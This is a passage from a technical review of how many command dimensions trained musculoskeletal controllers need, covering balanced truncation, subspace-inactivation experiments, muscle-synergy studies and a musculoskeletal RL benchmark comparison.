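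The optimal feedback that Kao and colleagues added quickly removed errors along the directions that mattered and let the others linger or even grow. In a further simulation, they shuffled the remaining errors among the neurons just before the movement, which spread the error over all directions without changing its total size. The reaches became distorted. This comparison separates the effect of the errors' direction from that of their size, which keeping only the top principal components does not do. However, it concerns simulated neurons, not the commands sent to individual muscles.

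Low variance alone does not prove that a direction is controlled, because mechanical coupling can also reduce variance. Valero-Cuevas and colleagues (2009) recorded muscle activity directly to avoid this problem.

### Balanced truncation

Engineers who simplify models of fluid flow also have to choose which directions to keep. They often use PCA, which they call proper orthogonal decomposition, to select the flow patterns with the most energy. *Balanced proper orthogonal decomposition* (Holmes, Lumley and colleagues, 2012) reports that some of these models perform poorly even when the chosen patterns capture more than 99% of the energy.

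Balanced truncation, which goes back to Moore (1981), in *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, ranks directions by how far the inputs drive the system along them and by how much they affect its output. For a linear system with state x, input u and output y,

x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Gx,

the two rankings come from two matrices called Gramians:

W_c = Σ AᵏBBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵏ,

W_o = Σ (Aᵀ)ᵏGᵀGAᵏ,

where k runs from zero to infinity. The controllability Gramian W_c is the covariance matrix of the state when independent random inputs of variance 1 drive the system. The observability Gramian W_o measures later consequences. If the state starts at v and receives no further input, vᵀW_ov is the sum of all the squared outputs that follow.

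Balanced truncation changes the coordinates until both matrices are diagonal and equal, with entries σᵢ, and then discards the coordinates with the smallest entries. In the simplest case, both matrices start out diagonal, and each σᵢ is the square root of the product of a coordinate's variance and sensitivity. Variances of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 in W_c and sensitivities of 1, 1 and 200 in W_o give σᵢ values of 0.95, 0.28 and 2.00, so the third coordinate ranks first despite having the smallest variance. Measuring it in a unit ten times smaller balances it, because its variance rises to 2.00 and its sensitivity falls to 2.00. The performance lost by removing each coordinate, shown in the table above, is half of σᵢ².

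The existing theory sorted directions into controllable or uncontrollable, and observable or unobservable, but an arbitrarily small change to a model could alter the number of directions in each class. Moore addressed this weakness by applying PCA to the system's responses to test signals. This gave him a graded measure that distinguished barely controllable directions from strongly controllable ones.

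Balancing removes the effect of the state's units, but *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (2007) notes that the result still depends on how the analyst measures the size of the inputs and outputs. For a controller, the analyst has to decide how many centimetres of position error are as bad as a given amount of effort. Standard balancing also requires a stable system. In the example with the growing error, W_o would contain the sum of 1.44ᵏ over all future steps, which is infinite.

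Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, extended the approach to non-linear systems. They replace W_c with W_x, the recorded second moments of the states, and W_o with W_g, the average squared gradient of future outputs with respect to the state. If P is the projection onto the directions that remain, they show that under a bell-curve assumption the mean squared error of the best prediction from those directions is at most a constant times

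tr[W_g(I − P)W_x(I − P)ᵀ].

If P removes one principal component, this expression becomes that component's variance times its sensitivity, so it generalizes the formula for a single command component. The expression is an upper bound on the error, so the actual error may be smaller.

Otto and colleagues test the method on a system with three variables:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 20x₁x₃ + u

ẋ₂ = −2x₂ + 20x₂x₃ + u

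ẋ₃ = −5x₃ + u

The third variable, x₃, decays fastest and has little variance, but while it is above 0.05, it makes x₁, the largest variable, grow. If all three start at 1 and there is no further input, x₁ climbs to about 25 in the first 0.6 time units before it decays. With x₃ removed, x₁ falls steadily from 1.

They also simulated a jet of fluid with 100,000 state variables and built models with 40 variables. PCA reconstructed the recorded flow with the smallest error at nearly all times, but the model built on it failed to reproduce the growth of the disturbance. This was probably because the growth began upstream, while the most energetic patterns lay mostly downstream. A balanced model based on the steady flow captured the early growth but diverged once non-linear effects became important. Their own method also captured the early growth and stayed physically plausible, though its later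 forecasts were inaccurate. Using sensitivity improved the choice of directions but didn't guarantee a good model. The same could be true for a walking body, which is also strongly non-linear because its feet strike the ground.

*Operator theoretic causality analysis of fluid flows using linearized dynamics* (2025) reports that, in a linear flow model, ten balanced coordinates preserved all the dominant causal interactions, while a reduction by PCA did not.

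*State-dependent convergence of Galerkin-based reduced-order models for Couette flow* (2025) explains that balanced directions needn't be at right angles to one another. They can also be fewer than the principal components a controller needs. Take two independent commands, a₁ with variance 1 and a₂ with variance 0.01, in a task that depends only on q = a₁ + 10a₂. Each command contributes a variance of 1 to q, so removing either principal component loses half of the variation in q, and a controller that uses principal components needs both. But the controller can instead replace the command with (q/2, q/20), which always produces the same q and lies along a single direction, so the functional dimension is one.

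Applying this to a trained controller would require the gradient of its performance with respect to its commands. The force calculation in *Burden, Bounty, or Bliss?* gives part of that gradient, but only over a short horizon. The simulated motor cortex shows that a pattern with no immediate effect on the joints can still shape later movement.

### Small components that are only noise

Many low-variance components probably do very little. The penalty-kick controller reached 95% of its normal performance with 120 components, so the other 170 or so together added only about 5%.

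Removing a component can also improve performance if it consists mostly of noise. Let the useful part of a component have variance λ_s and match the ideal command exactly, and let independent noise add variance λ_n. With the component in place, the noise costs ½sλ_n. Without it, the missing signal costs ½sλ_s. The net cost of removal is therefore

½s(λ_s − λ_n),

which is negative when there is more noise than signal. With a sensitivity of 200, a signal variance of 0.0001 and a noise variance of 0.0003, removing the component improves performance by 0.02. If the two variances are the other way round, removal costs 0.02. A high sensitivity makes a small signal valuable, but it makes small noise harmful to the same degree, so a variance and a sensitivity together can't show whether the controller is better off with the component.

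Noise in a trained controller can come from several sources. A recording may include random exploration, and a network trained to copy another will copy it imperfectly. The minimal intervention principle suggests that some noise may also come from harmless deviations the controller leaves uncorrected, because correcting them takes effort and may add noise for no benefit.

*Exciting Action* (2024), a study of how simulated humanoids learn to walk with muscles, relies on stronger support for discarding commands outside the synergies. It cites an earlier finding that synergies alone are enough to control musculoskeletal locomotion. In the procedure it describes, a first controller explores with all the muscles, and PCA or a similar method then extracts a smaller set of commands. If a controller can do the task with this set, the task doesn't require the discarded commands, though a frozen controller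 might still rely on them.

Even when a controller needs many small components, the number of directions that matter may be small. For example, commands might vary equally in 50 directions, only one of which affects performance. PCA cannot identify that direction, because every set of 50 perpendicular axes explains the variance equally well. If the important direction is spread evenly over the 50 components PCA returns, each carries 2% of the loss. Performance then recovers gradually as components are added, and it takes 48 of them to recover 95% of the loss, although one direction would have been enough. A slow recovery over many small components is therefore weak evidence that all of them matter separately.

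An analyst can look for noise by scaling a component instead of removing it. Multiplying its deviations from the mean by a factor κ gives a cost of

½s[(1 − κ)²λ_s + κ²λ_n],

which is lowest at κ = λ_s / (λ_s + λ_n). If performance peaks near κ = 1, the component is nearly all signal. A peak near zero indicates noise, and a peak at 0.75 would correspond to three parts signal to one part noise.

The test has to reduce the command to zero, because feedback can hide a dependence until very little of the command is left. In the example with the growing error, halving the correction raises the standard deviation of the error only from 0.010 to 0.0125. The error grows without limit only when κ falls below about 0.17.

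## What a fall in performance does and does not show

When a controller fails under control subspace inactivation (CSI), it may have lost commands that the task requires. But the altered commands may also have moved the body into states that were absent from the network's training, where its remaining commands are poor. An and colleagues raise this objection to their own experiments, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a frozen controller.

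### Failing in unfamiliar states

In the earlier example of the toppling body, the lean x grows by 20% at each step, and two actuators each receive the command −0.4x. Now suppose a steady wind also adds 0.15 to the lean at every step, blowing from the left in half of the runs and from the right in the others. The body falls if the lean passes 1. With both actuators working, the next lean is 0.4x + 0.15, so the lean settles at 0.25. Suppose also that training included no lean above 0.5, and that beyond this point the network's command to each actuator stays at −0.2.

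When one actuator is held at its mean command of zero, the lean climbs from 0.25 to 0.35, 0.43, 0.49 and 0.55, which takes it out of the familiar range. The network's command then stops growing, and the lean passes 1 at the tenth step. If the command had continued to follow −0.4x, the lean would have settled at 0.75 and the body would have stayed up. The remaining actuator was strong enough, but the network had not learned to use it properly at that angle.

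Small risks of this kind add up over an episode. Suppose the altered commands have a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of taking the body out of familiar states. If the network recovers at once, it loses an average of 0.15 of its 150 steps. If it never recovers, it loses about 11 steps on average, and 14% of episodes end outside familiar states.

Arnold's training gives an idea of how much unfamiliar states reduce performance in practice. Besides the walking result described earlier, An and colleagues compare learning from the specialists' states with learning from the network's own states on other tasks. The figures are percentages of specialist performance.

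| Task | Trained on specialists' states | Trained on its own states |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow | 97 | 97 |
| Reaching with the index, middle, ring or little finger | 99–100 | 100 |
| Moving an object into a box | 86 | 99 |
| Turning a die | 84 | 98 |
| Rotating balls, varied speed and weight | 91 | 94 |
| Rotating balls, fixed speed, clockwise | 62 | 99 |
| Rotating balls, fixed speed, counter-clockwise | 34 | 98 |
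| Walking to a target | 7 | 91 |

Unfamiliar states barely affect performance in finger reaching but severely reduce it in walking. They also matter more in the fixed-speed ball tasks than in the harder version with varied balls, probably because training on varied balls exposes a network to a wider range of states. The objection is therefore strongest for walking, where Simos and colleagues found that the controller needed almost all its dimensions. Walking may require those dimensions, or the controller may be unable to handle the slightly odd postures that result when some are removed.

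This objection doesn't matter to an engineer who wants to disconnect part of an existing controller without changing its weights, because the robot will meet the same unfamiliar states and fall for the same reason. By the definition used so far, the controller does depend on those commands. The objection casts doubt on the further inference from "this controller fails without them" to "the task can't be done without them".

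An analyst can also check directly whether the observations had already left their normal range when performance began to fall. This requires a comparison with fresh, unaltered runs, because they also produce some out-of-range observations. In a walker with 309 inputs, if each input independently leaves its normal range once in a thousand steps, 27% of observations from unaltered runs will have at least one input out of range.

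Another option is to remove the commands only briefly. In the example above, the lean is still 0.49 after three steps without the actuator, and it returns to 0.25 when the actuator is restored. A short removal keeps the network close to the states it usually encounters, but it misses failures that take longer to develop.

### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians have argued for years about a similar test, which measures how much a trained prediction model depends on one of its inputs. They shuffle that input's values among the cases and record how much worse the predictions become. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain why this goes wrong when the inputs are correlated. If the inputs include both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling one of them creates records of pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for cases unlike any in its training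 data.

They showed this on artificial data with ten inputs of known importance. Two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, and three others had the same true effect as those two. Random forests (which average many decision trees) and small neural networks both ranked the correlated pair above the three equally important inputs, and often above another input whose effect was 20% larger. When the inputs were independent, both methods ranked them correctly. A linear model ranked them correctly in both cases because it applies the same rule outside the data as inside. The rule −0.4x would have kept the toppling body upright for the same reason.

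Hooker and Mentch recommend, as one remedy, removing the input and training a new model without it. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) points out that this answers a different question. It measures how much predictive power is lost without the input, whereas shuffling measures how much a fixed model uses it. If two inputs are copies of each other and a model uses both, shuffling one harms the model's predictions, but a new model trained without that input does as well as the original did before the shuffling.

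Another remedy is to shuffle less freely. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three ways to keep the altered cases close to the original data, and reports that they identify the important variables far better than free shuffling does. For a walking controller, this would mean replacing a component's value with one from the same point in another stride. The two situations must still differ, because a controller without random noise or memory always sends the same command for the same observation, so a replacement from an identical situation would change nothing.

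CSI has one advantage over shuffling because it alters the network's outputs rather than its inputs, so the first observation after the change is still normal. Its disadvantage is that a controller's bad command makes the next observation more unusual, whereas a prediction model's error on one case doesn't affect the next.

### Retraining inside a restricted subspace

To answer the objection, An and colleagues let controllers practise under the restriction. Retraining Arnold would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small network for each of the 14 tasks, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Each network first learned to copy a specialist for 5 million steps, unrestricted. The researchers then confined its commands to a subspace with a chosen number of dimensions and trained it for another 5 million steps, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation. They used three random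 seeds and compared the results with those of frozen networks, which were restricted without further training.

After extra training with reinforcement learning, controllers in the elbow, reaching and fixed-speed ball tasks recovered their performance with fewer dimensions than the frozen controllers needed, but controllers in the hardest tasks performed worse. The paper's methods section, however, lists only the two fixed-speed ball tasks as successes and describes reinforcement learning as destabilising the controller in most tasks. These descriptions can both be true if some controllers improved when limited to few dimensions and got worse with more, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about the elbow and reaching results.

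Imitation mostly reproduced the frozen curves, again except in the two fixed-speed ball tasks. An and colleagues conclude that CSI gives a reasonable upper bound on functional dimension.

When reinforcement learning fails with some action dimensions missing, the failure is weak evidence that a controller depends on them if the algorithm also fails with all of them available. The transformer that An and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone, with every muscle available, reached 0% of specialist performance in moving an object, 0.5% in walking and 3% in turning a die. Even for a network that had already learned to copy the specialists, further reinforcement learning improved performance only after the researchers reset the exploration noise and cut the learning rate to two millionths. The natural check is to give a controller the same extra training without the restriction. If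 its performance still falls, the restriction isn't the cause.

Three seeds also give only an imprecise estimate of the mean. If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±10 points, which is too wide to detect small differences between curves.

The recoveries are more informative, because poor training can't explain a success. The clearest ones came in the two fixed-speed ball tasks, where unfamiliar states hurt performance more than in any other task except walking. This suggests that the frozen controllers failed partly because they encountered unfamiliar states, but the comparison is loose, since one experiment used a large multi-task network and the other used small single-task ones.

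There are at least two other explanations. Reinforcement learning may have found a different way to rotate the balls, one that needs fewer independent commands. It may also have found better directions, since the methods section describes the subspace as "learnable", which means training could turn it away from the principal components. Retraining with a learnable subspace therefore tests whether some set of k directions is enough, whereas the frozen test is specific to the top k components. A controller could succeed after retraining even if unfamiliar states had never been a problem for it. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar states, one would have to retrain with the directions fixed and then check whether the controller had kept its old strategy.

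### What imitation can find

Imitation didn't wreck the controllers, which makes it look like the safer form of retraining. However, its agreement with the frozen curves is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training objective pushes the controller towards the commands that CSI already sends.

The controller learns by minimising the squared difference between its command and the specialist's command e. Suppose that its commands must have the form m + Uz, where m is the mean command, the columns of U are k perpendicular directions of length one, and z holds the k strengths that the network can choose. The squared error then splits into two parts:

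‖e − m − Uz‖² = ‖Uᵀ(e − m) − z‖² + ‖(I − UUᵀ)(e − m)‖².

The network has no influence on the second part, which is whatever the specialist does outside the subspace. It can reduce the first part to zero by choosing z = Uᵀ(e − m), and the body then receives

m + UUᵀ(e − m).

This is the CSI formula with the specialist's command in place of the controller's. The two commands are nearly the same because the controller had already learned to copy the specialist. With fixed directions, imitation trains the controller to do what the frozen controller was already doing.

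A learnable subspace doesn't help much. Training can change U to reduce the second part of the error, but the directions that minimize it are the leading principal components of the specialist's commands, because PCA solves the same problem.

A controller trained by imitation can fail at a task that needs only one direction, as the joint with two opposing muscles shows. The joint's shared component has a variance of 0.080, and its difference component has a variance of 0.002. Suppose a controller is limited to one learnable direction and trained to swing the limb. If it keeps the shared direction, its average copying error is 0.002, but the limb never moves. If it keeps the difference direction, it reproduces the torque exactly, but its copying error is 0.080, forty times as large. Imitation training therefore favors the controller that fails. Reinforcement learning doesn't compare the controller's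 commands with the specialist's, so it can reveal that one direction is enough.

Imitation has another weakness as an answer to the objection. The specialist is meant to supply the right command for every state the restricted controller reaches, but it never trained under the restriction either. In a posture that only a restricted body gets into, the specialist's commands may be no better than the restricted controller's.

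The imitation result excludes one explanation. A frozen network might have failed because it copied the specialist badly in new states, even though the specialist's projected commands would have worked there. Practice in those states should have fixed this, but it made little difference in most tasks. The exceptions are also consistent with the algebra, because the best subspace for copying depends on the states the controller visits, and a restricted controller visits different ones. In a task that is sensitive to its states, the learned directions may therefore move away from the original components.

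### An upper bound on what the task needs

If functional dimension means the number of leading components this controller needs, CSI measures it directly, apart from sampling error. CSI is an upper bound on a different quantity, the number of dimensions the best possible controller would need for the task.

Retraining is not needed to put an upper bound on the number of action dimensions a task requires. If a frozen controller succeeds with its actions projected onto 12 components, the controller and projection together form a controller that succeeds with 12 dimensions. The task therefore requires at most 12, whatever happened to the controllers that failed with 11, and even if reinforcement learning later makes a 12-dimensional controller worse. The bound requires only that the success was not luck and that "success" means the same thing throughout.

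But an upper bound can be far too high, and the unfamiliar-state objection is a reason to expect that it often is. In the ball tasks, retrained controllers worked with fewer dimensions than the frozen count, so that count can exceed what the task needs.

This conflicts with another claim in the same paper, that variance-based analyses "systematically underestimate the dimensionality required for successful task performance". Comparing an estimate with a number that may be too high can't show that the estimate is too low. Suppose variance analysis gives five components and the frozen controller needs 12. If 12 is only an upper bound on what the task needs, the true number could be three, and variance analysis would have overestimated it.

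The conflict disappears if the claim is about the controller as trained. That controller needs 12 of its leading components. An analyst who looked only at variance would have kept five, and the controller would have failed. The laboratory's other papers also make claims about the output of a single network. Simos and colleagues define the dimensionality of a control signal by the components needed to recover full performance, and Wang and colleagues write that signal reconstruction may underestimate "the functional dimensionality of control signals".

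Showing that variance analysis underestimates how many action dimensions a task needs would require a lower bound on that number, which is much harder to get. Failed training runs can't provide one, no matter how many there are. Counting the task's requirements doesn't provide one either, because a controller can use the same command for different purposes at different times. For example, a driver controls only speed and steering but can park a car at any position and angle, which takes three numbers to describe.

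### Removing commands throughout training

Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, trained controllers for a four-legged robot without certain commands from the start. Like the CSI papers, the study is a simulation, but it comes from a different laboratory and its robot uses motors instead of muscles. A trained network sends 25 commands, 100 times a second, to a conventional controller that works out the joint torques. The commands fall into five groups with plain physical meanings, such as where each foot should land or how hard it should push.

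The researchers trained five more networks from scratch, each with one group of action dimensions held at a neutral value throughout training and testing. For example, in the network without foothold commands, a standard formula determined where each foot landed. Each network could adapt its use of the remaining groups from the beginning, so none lost a group it had been trained to use.

Each episode tested a controller by suddenly changing the trotting robot's velocity in one of six directions, by one of ten amounts from 0.5 to 5 metres per second. Each of the 60 combinations had 100 episodes. The robot counted as surviving if its body did not touch the ground or tilt too far in the next 5.5 seconds.

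| Commands held neutral | Number of commands | Survival | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.43% | – |
| Foothold positions | 8 | 66.60% | 10.83 |
| Body velocity | 3 | 75.06% | 2.37 |
| Foot forces | 12 | 75.93% | 1.50 |
| Gait timing | 1 | 76.31% | 1.12 |
| Body height | 1 | 76.86% | 0.57 |

The foothold commands clearly matter most. The order of the other four groups is much less certain, because the researchers trained only one network for each row. In their main experiment, three networks trained in the same way had survival rates with a standard deviation of 1.15 points. With that much variation, the difference between two such networks has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The foothold loss is nearly seven times that, but the losses for forces, timing and height are all smaller than it.

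Average survival also hides opposite effects. Banuş and colleagues calculated the push at which half of the robots fall. Without foothold commands, this threshold dropped by 1.19 metres per second for pushes to the left and 0.93 for pushes to the right, but rose by 0.31 for downward pushes. Fixing the gait timing lowered the threshold for upward pushes by 0.62 but hardly changed the average. Fixing the forces raised the threshold for backward pushes by 0.40. Each group had only one network, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the drops for sideways pushes without foothold commands are large.

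All five restricted controllers survived every episode that had no push. An experimenter who tested only undisturbed trotting would have concluded that any single group could be removed without harm. The conventional controller can maintain a basic trot with fixed settings, so the learned commands mainly help it handle disturbances.

The twelve force commands make up almost half of the command vector, yet removing them lowered performance by only 1.5 points. This small drop does not show that the full controller ignores them. Banuş and colleagues suggest that other commands compensate when a group is missing. The conventional controller also adjusts the forces it receives before they reach the legs, which may make precise force commands less important. And the neutral setting still commanded each standing leg to push upwards with 125 newtons, so the test removed only the network's control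 over the forces.

They removed only one group at a time, so two groups that can replace each other would both look unimportant. They also didn't compare the losses with the variance of the commands, so their result can't show whether variance would have picked out the foothold group.

### Reliance and necessity

Removing a command at test time can give the opposite result from removing it during training, and both results can be correct. The first test shows whether a finished controller relies on the command, while the second shows how much of the performance a new controller can achieve without it.

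| Frozen controller without the commands | Controller trained without them | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Neither the controller nor the task needs them |
| Fails | Succeeds | The controller relies on them, but the task doesn't need them |
| Fails | Fails | The controller relies on them, and the task may need them |
| Succeeds | Fails | The task doesn't need them, and the training went wrong |

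The fixed-speed ball tasks belong in the second row for dimensions where the frozen networks failed and the retrained ones recovered. Tasks belong in the fourth row if a restricted controller worked while frozen but stopped working after reinforcement learning. The published CSI counts for the penalty kick and the KINESIS walk describe only frozen controllers, so the commands those controllers lost could belong in either the second or third row.

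The first column is blank for the robot study because Banuş and colleagues never froze the full controller and removed its force commands. They could still run this test on their existing network by holding the forces at 125 newtons. If the robot then fell far more often than it did under the network trained with fixed forces, the full controller would rely heavily on the force commands, even though training without them lowered performance by only 1.5 points.

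The two tests also suit different decisions. A robot designer can remove dimensions during training to find out which actuators or command channels are worth building. If the controller is already in service, its operator needs to test the frozen network, because the controller will not have been retrained when a motor fails in the field.

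## Whether few commands are enough for good control

Inactivation experiments show how many components a trained controller needs, but not whether another controller could do well with only a few commands. Many movement scientists think one could, and that animals control their many muscles this way.

### Two explanations for low-dimensional commands

According to the simplification hypothesis, muscle recordings are low-dimensional because the brain controls the muscles through a few synergies. According to the by-product hypothesis, the low dimensionality comes from the body and the task. For example, a cyclist's feet have to follow the pedals, so the activity of the leg muscles repeats with every turn. A few components may explain most of that activity even if the brain sets each muscle separately.

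Both hypotheses predict a small variance dimension, so PCA can't distinguish between them. They make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the task, the body or the commands.

| Test | If the brain simplifies control | If low dimensionality is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Change the task | The same few synergies recur | Synergies change with the task |
| Change the force each muscle produces | People adapt faster if their old synergies can still do the task | Old synergies make no difference |
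| Remove all commands outside the synergies | Performance hardly changes | Performance may fall |
| Train a new controller to use only synergies | It learns quickly and performs well | It may perform worse |

Wang and colleagues removed commands in this way from their penalty-kick controller, and they suggest that low dimensionality is "a consequence of and not a requirement for good motor control". Part of this is well supported. Their network could set each muscle separately, and its commands still had a small variance dimension, so low dimensionality can arise without built-in synergies. Finding low dimensionality in a recording is therefore weak evidence that the brain uses built-in synergies. The controller also needed far more components than its variance dimension, so a controller can succeed without being that low-dimensional.

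But neither finding shows that a controller with fewer commands would do worse, or that brains work like this network. The network was also built on another that had learned to imitate 1.8 hours of recorded human movement. If people do use synergies, their movements may reflect them, and a network that copies those movements could acquire some of the same structure.

### Virtual surgery

Berger and colleagues (2013) tested the prediction about changed muscle forces on eight people. *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns* (Dal'Bello, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and models its results. Participants tensed their muscles without moving, and a computer converted the muscles' electrical activity into a virtual force that moved a cursor. The experimenters then changed the direction in which each muscle pulled the cursor,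 as if a surgeon had reattached the tendons elsewhere.

The participants' existing synergies could still push the cursor in every direction after a "compatible" surgery but not after an "incompatible" one, even though the individual muscles still could.

Suppose four equally strong muscles pull a cursor left or right, and a person always activates muscles 1 and 2 together (synergy A) and muscles 3 and 4 together (synergy B).

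| Mapping | Muscle 1 | Muscle 2 | Muscle 3 | Muscle 4 | Synergy A | Synergy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right | Right | Left | Left | Right | Left |
| Compatible | Left | Left | Right | Right | Left | Right |
| Incompatible | Right | Left | Right | Left | No force | No force |

After the compatible surgery, the person only has to use synergy A where they used synergy B before. After the incompatible surgery, neither synergy moves the cursor. Muscles 1 and 3 can still pull the cursor right, but the person has to learn to activate them without muscles 2 and 4.

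A person who controlled each muscle separately should find compatible and incompatible surgeries equally hard. In the experiment, participants adapted more slowly to the incompatible ones. As they practised, they learned new combinations of muscles, so their original synergies described their muscle activity less accurately, and this decline was larger than after compatible surgeries.

Dal’Bello and colleagues built a model that learns in both ways. It produces muscle activations m from synergies W and their strengths c, and the muscles produce a force f:

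m = Wc, f = Hm.

H describes how the muscles pull. The model doesn't know H in advance, so it keeps an estimate Ĥ and improves it with practice. After each attempt it compares the force with the target and uses the error e to adjust both the strengths and the synergies. Leaving out a penalty on effort, the adjustments for a single target are proportional to

change in c: −(ĤW)ᵀe,

change in W: −Ĥᵀe cᵀ.

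These formulas explain why the incompatible surgery is harder. In the four-muscle example, HW gives the force from each synergy, and after the incompatible surgery both entries are zero. Once Ĥ matches the new mapping, the error no longer changes c, so the model can improve only by changing the synergies. In simulations with five synergies, eight targets and a two-dimensional force, the error fell much more slowly after incompatible surgeries. The original synergies also described muscle activity less well afterwards, although the decline was smaller than in people.

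This is the best evidence here for simplification in people, because old synergies can solve the task after only one of the two surgeries. The model adds less support than the experiment because it contains synergies by design. Its success shows that synergies can produce slow adaptation, but doesn't rule out other causes. For example, someone without fixed synergies might also try familiar combinations of muscles first and take longer to discover unfamiliar ones.

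The participants' new muscle patterns are also evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which synergies limit what people can do. Dal'Bello and colleagues cite a later experiment in which participants kept the new patterns when they moved on to a compatible surgery, without harming their performance on the original task. Synergies may therefore be a good default that people can depart from when a task requires it.

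The same experiment would be easy to run on a simulated controller. One could remap a trained network's muscles in two ways, one that still lets its leading components do the task and one that doesn't, and compare how fast it relearns. Slower relearning after the second remapping would show that a network trained without built-in synergies can also produce the effect.

### Synergies as a help in learning

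*SAR*, from 2023, gives new controllers synergies extracted from the muscle activity of earlier ones. In its walking experiment, a network that controlled 80 leg muscles was first trained for 1.5 million training steps, too few for it to learn to walk. The researchers then extracted 20 synergies from its muscle activity, using PCA followed by independent component analysis, a related method that looks for statistically independent sources. The 20 synergies accounted for over 80% of the variance in that activity.

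A second network then trained for another 1.5 million steps, setting only the strengths of those 20 synergies. It walked 11.7 metres on average, while a network that controlled the muscles separately for all 3 million steps walked 0.8 metres. New networks with the same synergies also learned to walk diagonally and on hills, stairs and uneven ground. They covered about 8 metres on average across the four conditions, compared with about half a metre without synergies.

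So a controller can make a body with 80 muscles walk forward using only 20 numbers. The walking controller of Simos and colleagues needed almost all its components, which seems to contradict this result, but it had learned with every muscle available and so never had to manage with fewer. It also had to walk to any nearby point, whereas the 20-number controller mostly had to keep going forward.

In a hand experiment in *SAR*, a network that used synergies learned to turn 100 different objects to a chosen orientation. It succeeded in more than 70% of trials, while networks without synergies succeeded in fewer than 20%. One of these had first practised on the same eight easier objects as the successful network, so the extra practice doesn't explain the difference. But the successful network produced 59 numbers, 20 for the synergies and one for each of the 39 muscles, so it didn't control the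 hand with few commands. It blended the two sets and could still adjust any muscle on its own.

The network gave the most weight to the first eight synergies, which held about 60% of the variance in the original recording. With only those eight, it learned to turn real-world objects about twice as fast as without synergies. High-variance synergies therefore seem useful for learning. But their weights don't show what the finished controller would lose without the other synergies, for the same reason that a large variance doesn't.

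The leg synergies can't have been the components that skilled walking relied on, because the network they came from couldn't walk. They probably helped by making related muscles act together while the new network explored. *SAR* therefore tests what helps a controller learn, not what a finished controller uses. Testing whether the finished hand controller still needs the separate muscle commands would require control subspace inactivation (CSI).

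The size of the advantage also depends on how long the other networks train. KINESIS learned to walk without synergies, but it imitated recorded motion and trained for much longer.

### Compressing 416 commands

*MSK-Bench* tests compression on a body with 416 muscles. A network trained on expert demonstrations compresses each command into 128, 64, 32 or 16 numbers, then expands these into 416 muscle activations. With 128 numbers, controllers earned higher rewards than uncompressed ones during the part of training where the two can be compared. With fewer numbers, the controllers performed worse and the network reconstructed the expert commands less accurately.

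The researchers also disturbed the finished controllers in three ways. They added random noise to the commands, added it to the observations, and randomly raised or lowered each muscle's strength by up to 20%. At several levels of disturbance, the controller with 128 numbers succeeded more often than the uncompressed one. This is unexpected if low-variance components mainly correct errors, because compression should then do the most harm under such disturbances.

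This looks like strong evidence for simplification, but the compression works differently from a limit on the number of commands.

1. The controller produces a full command with 416 numbers.
2. An encoder compresses it to 128 numbers or fewer. A decoder then rebuilds all 416 activations from these numbers and the current length, velocity, force and activation of the muscles.
3. The body receives the original command, except where a muscle's value differs from the rebuilt one by more than a fixed tolerance. Those values move to the edge of the tolerance.

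With a tolerance of 0.05, for instance, a muscle with an original command of 0.50 and a rebuilt command of 0.48 receives 0.50. If the rebuilt command is 0.30, it receives 0.35. Small differences between the original and rebuilt commands therefore reach the body unchanged, in any of the 416 directions. The balance correction in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.012, so nearly all of it would reach the body even if the encoder had lost it completely.

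CSI does almost the opposite. It leaves the large components intact and removes the small ones entirely. The *MSK-Bench* result shows that keeping a controller close to a compressed version of expert behaviour can help it learn. Because the two methods differ in this way, the result can't show whether a controller can do without its low-variance components.

The decoder also contributes knowledge, since it learned from experts and receives the state of every muscle. The uncompressed controller had no such help. Training the same encoder and decoder with 416 numbers between them could separate the benefit of compression from that of expert knowledge.

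The filter may also make the noise test easier. The benchmark adds command noise to the controller's output, and if it does so before the filter, the filter removes any noise that exceeds the tolerance. The observation noise and the changes in muscle strength don't have this problem.

Compression changed how the controllers used their muscles, and not always for the better. In walking, the activity of the biceps femoris, at the back of the thigh, matched human recordings more closely with compression (a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.84 without it). The correlation for the vastus lateralis, at the front of the thigh, fell from 0.73 to 0.21. These correlations measure only how similar the shapes of the activity are, after a time shift chosen to give the best fit.

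### Fewer commands or better exploration

The main comparison in *MSK-Bench* covers 22 tasks and includes DynSyn, which gives groups of related muscles a shared command and then adjusts individual muscles. The benchmark combines DynSyn with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Another method, DepRL, keeps a separate command for every muscle. To explore during training, it adds coordinated movements generated from the recent relationship between muscle commands and the body's response.

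| | DynSyn with SAC | DepRL | SAC alone | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 6 balance and posture tasks | 57% | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Success in 6 locomotion tasks | 81% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Success in 10 interaction tasks | 31% | 51% | 3% | 7% |
| Average over all 22 tasks | 52% | 48% | 13% | 3% |
| Tasks with any success | 16 | 22 | 4 | 1 |

DynSyn quadruples the average success of SAC, which supports the idea that grouping muscles helps. But DepRL does nearly as well on average without grouping them, and it is the only method that succeeds at least occasionally in every task. Ordinary algorithms may therefore struggle mainly because independent random noise rarely produces useful movements, not because there are too many commands.

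Grouping helps most in locomotion, where the same movements repeat, and DepRL does better in interaction tasks such as catching an object. This may be because a shared command suits a regular gait but hinders tasks that need unusual combinations of muscles. The comparison can't confirm this, because the methods also differ in network size, training schedule and the amount of parallel simulation. The released settings use a single random seed, so another training run might change how the methods rank on some tasks.

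### Three ways to return a ball

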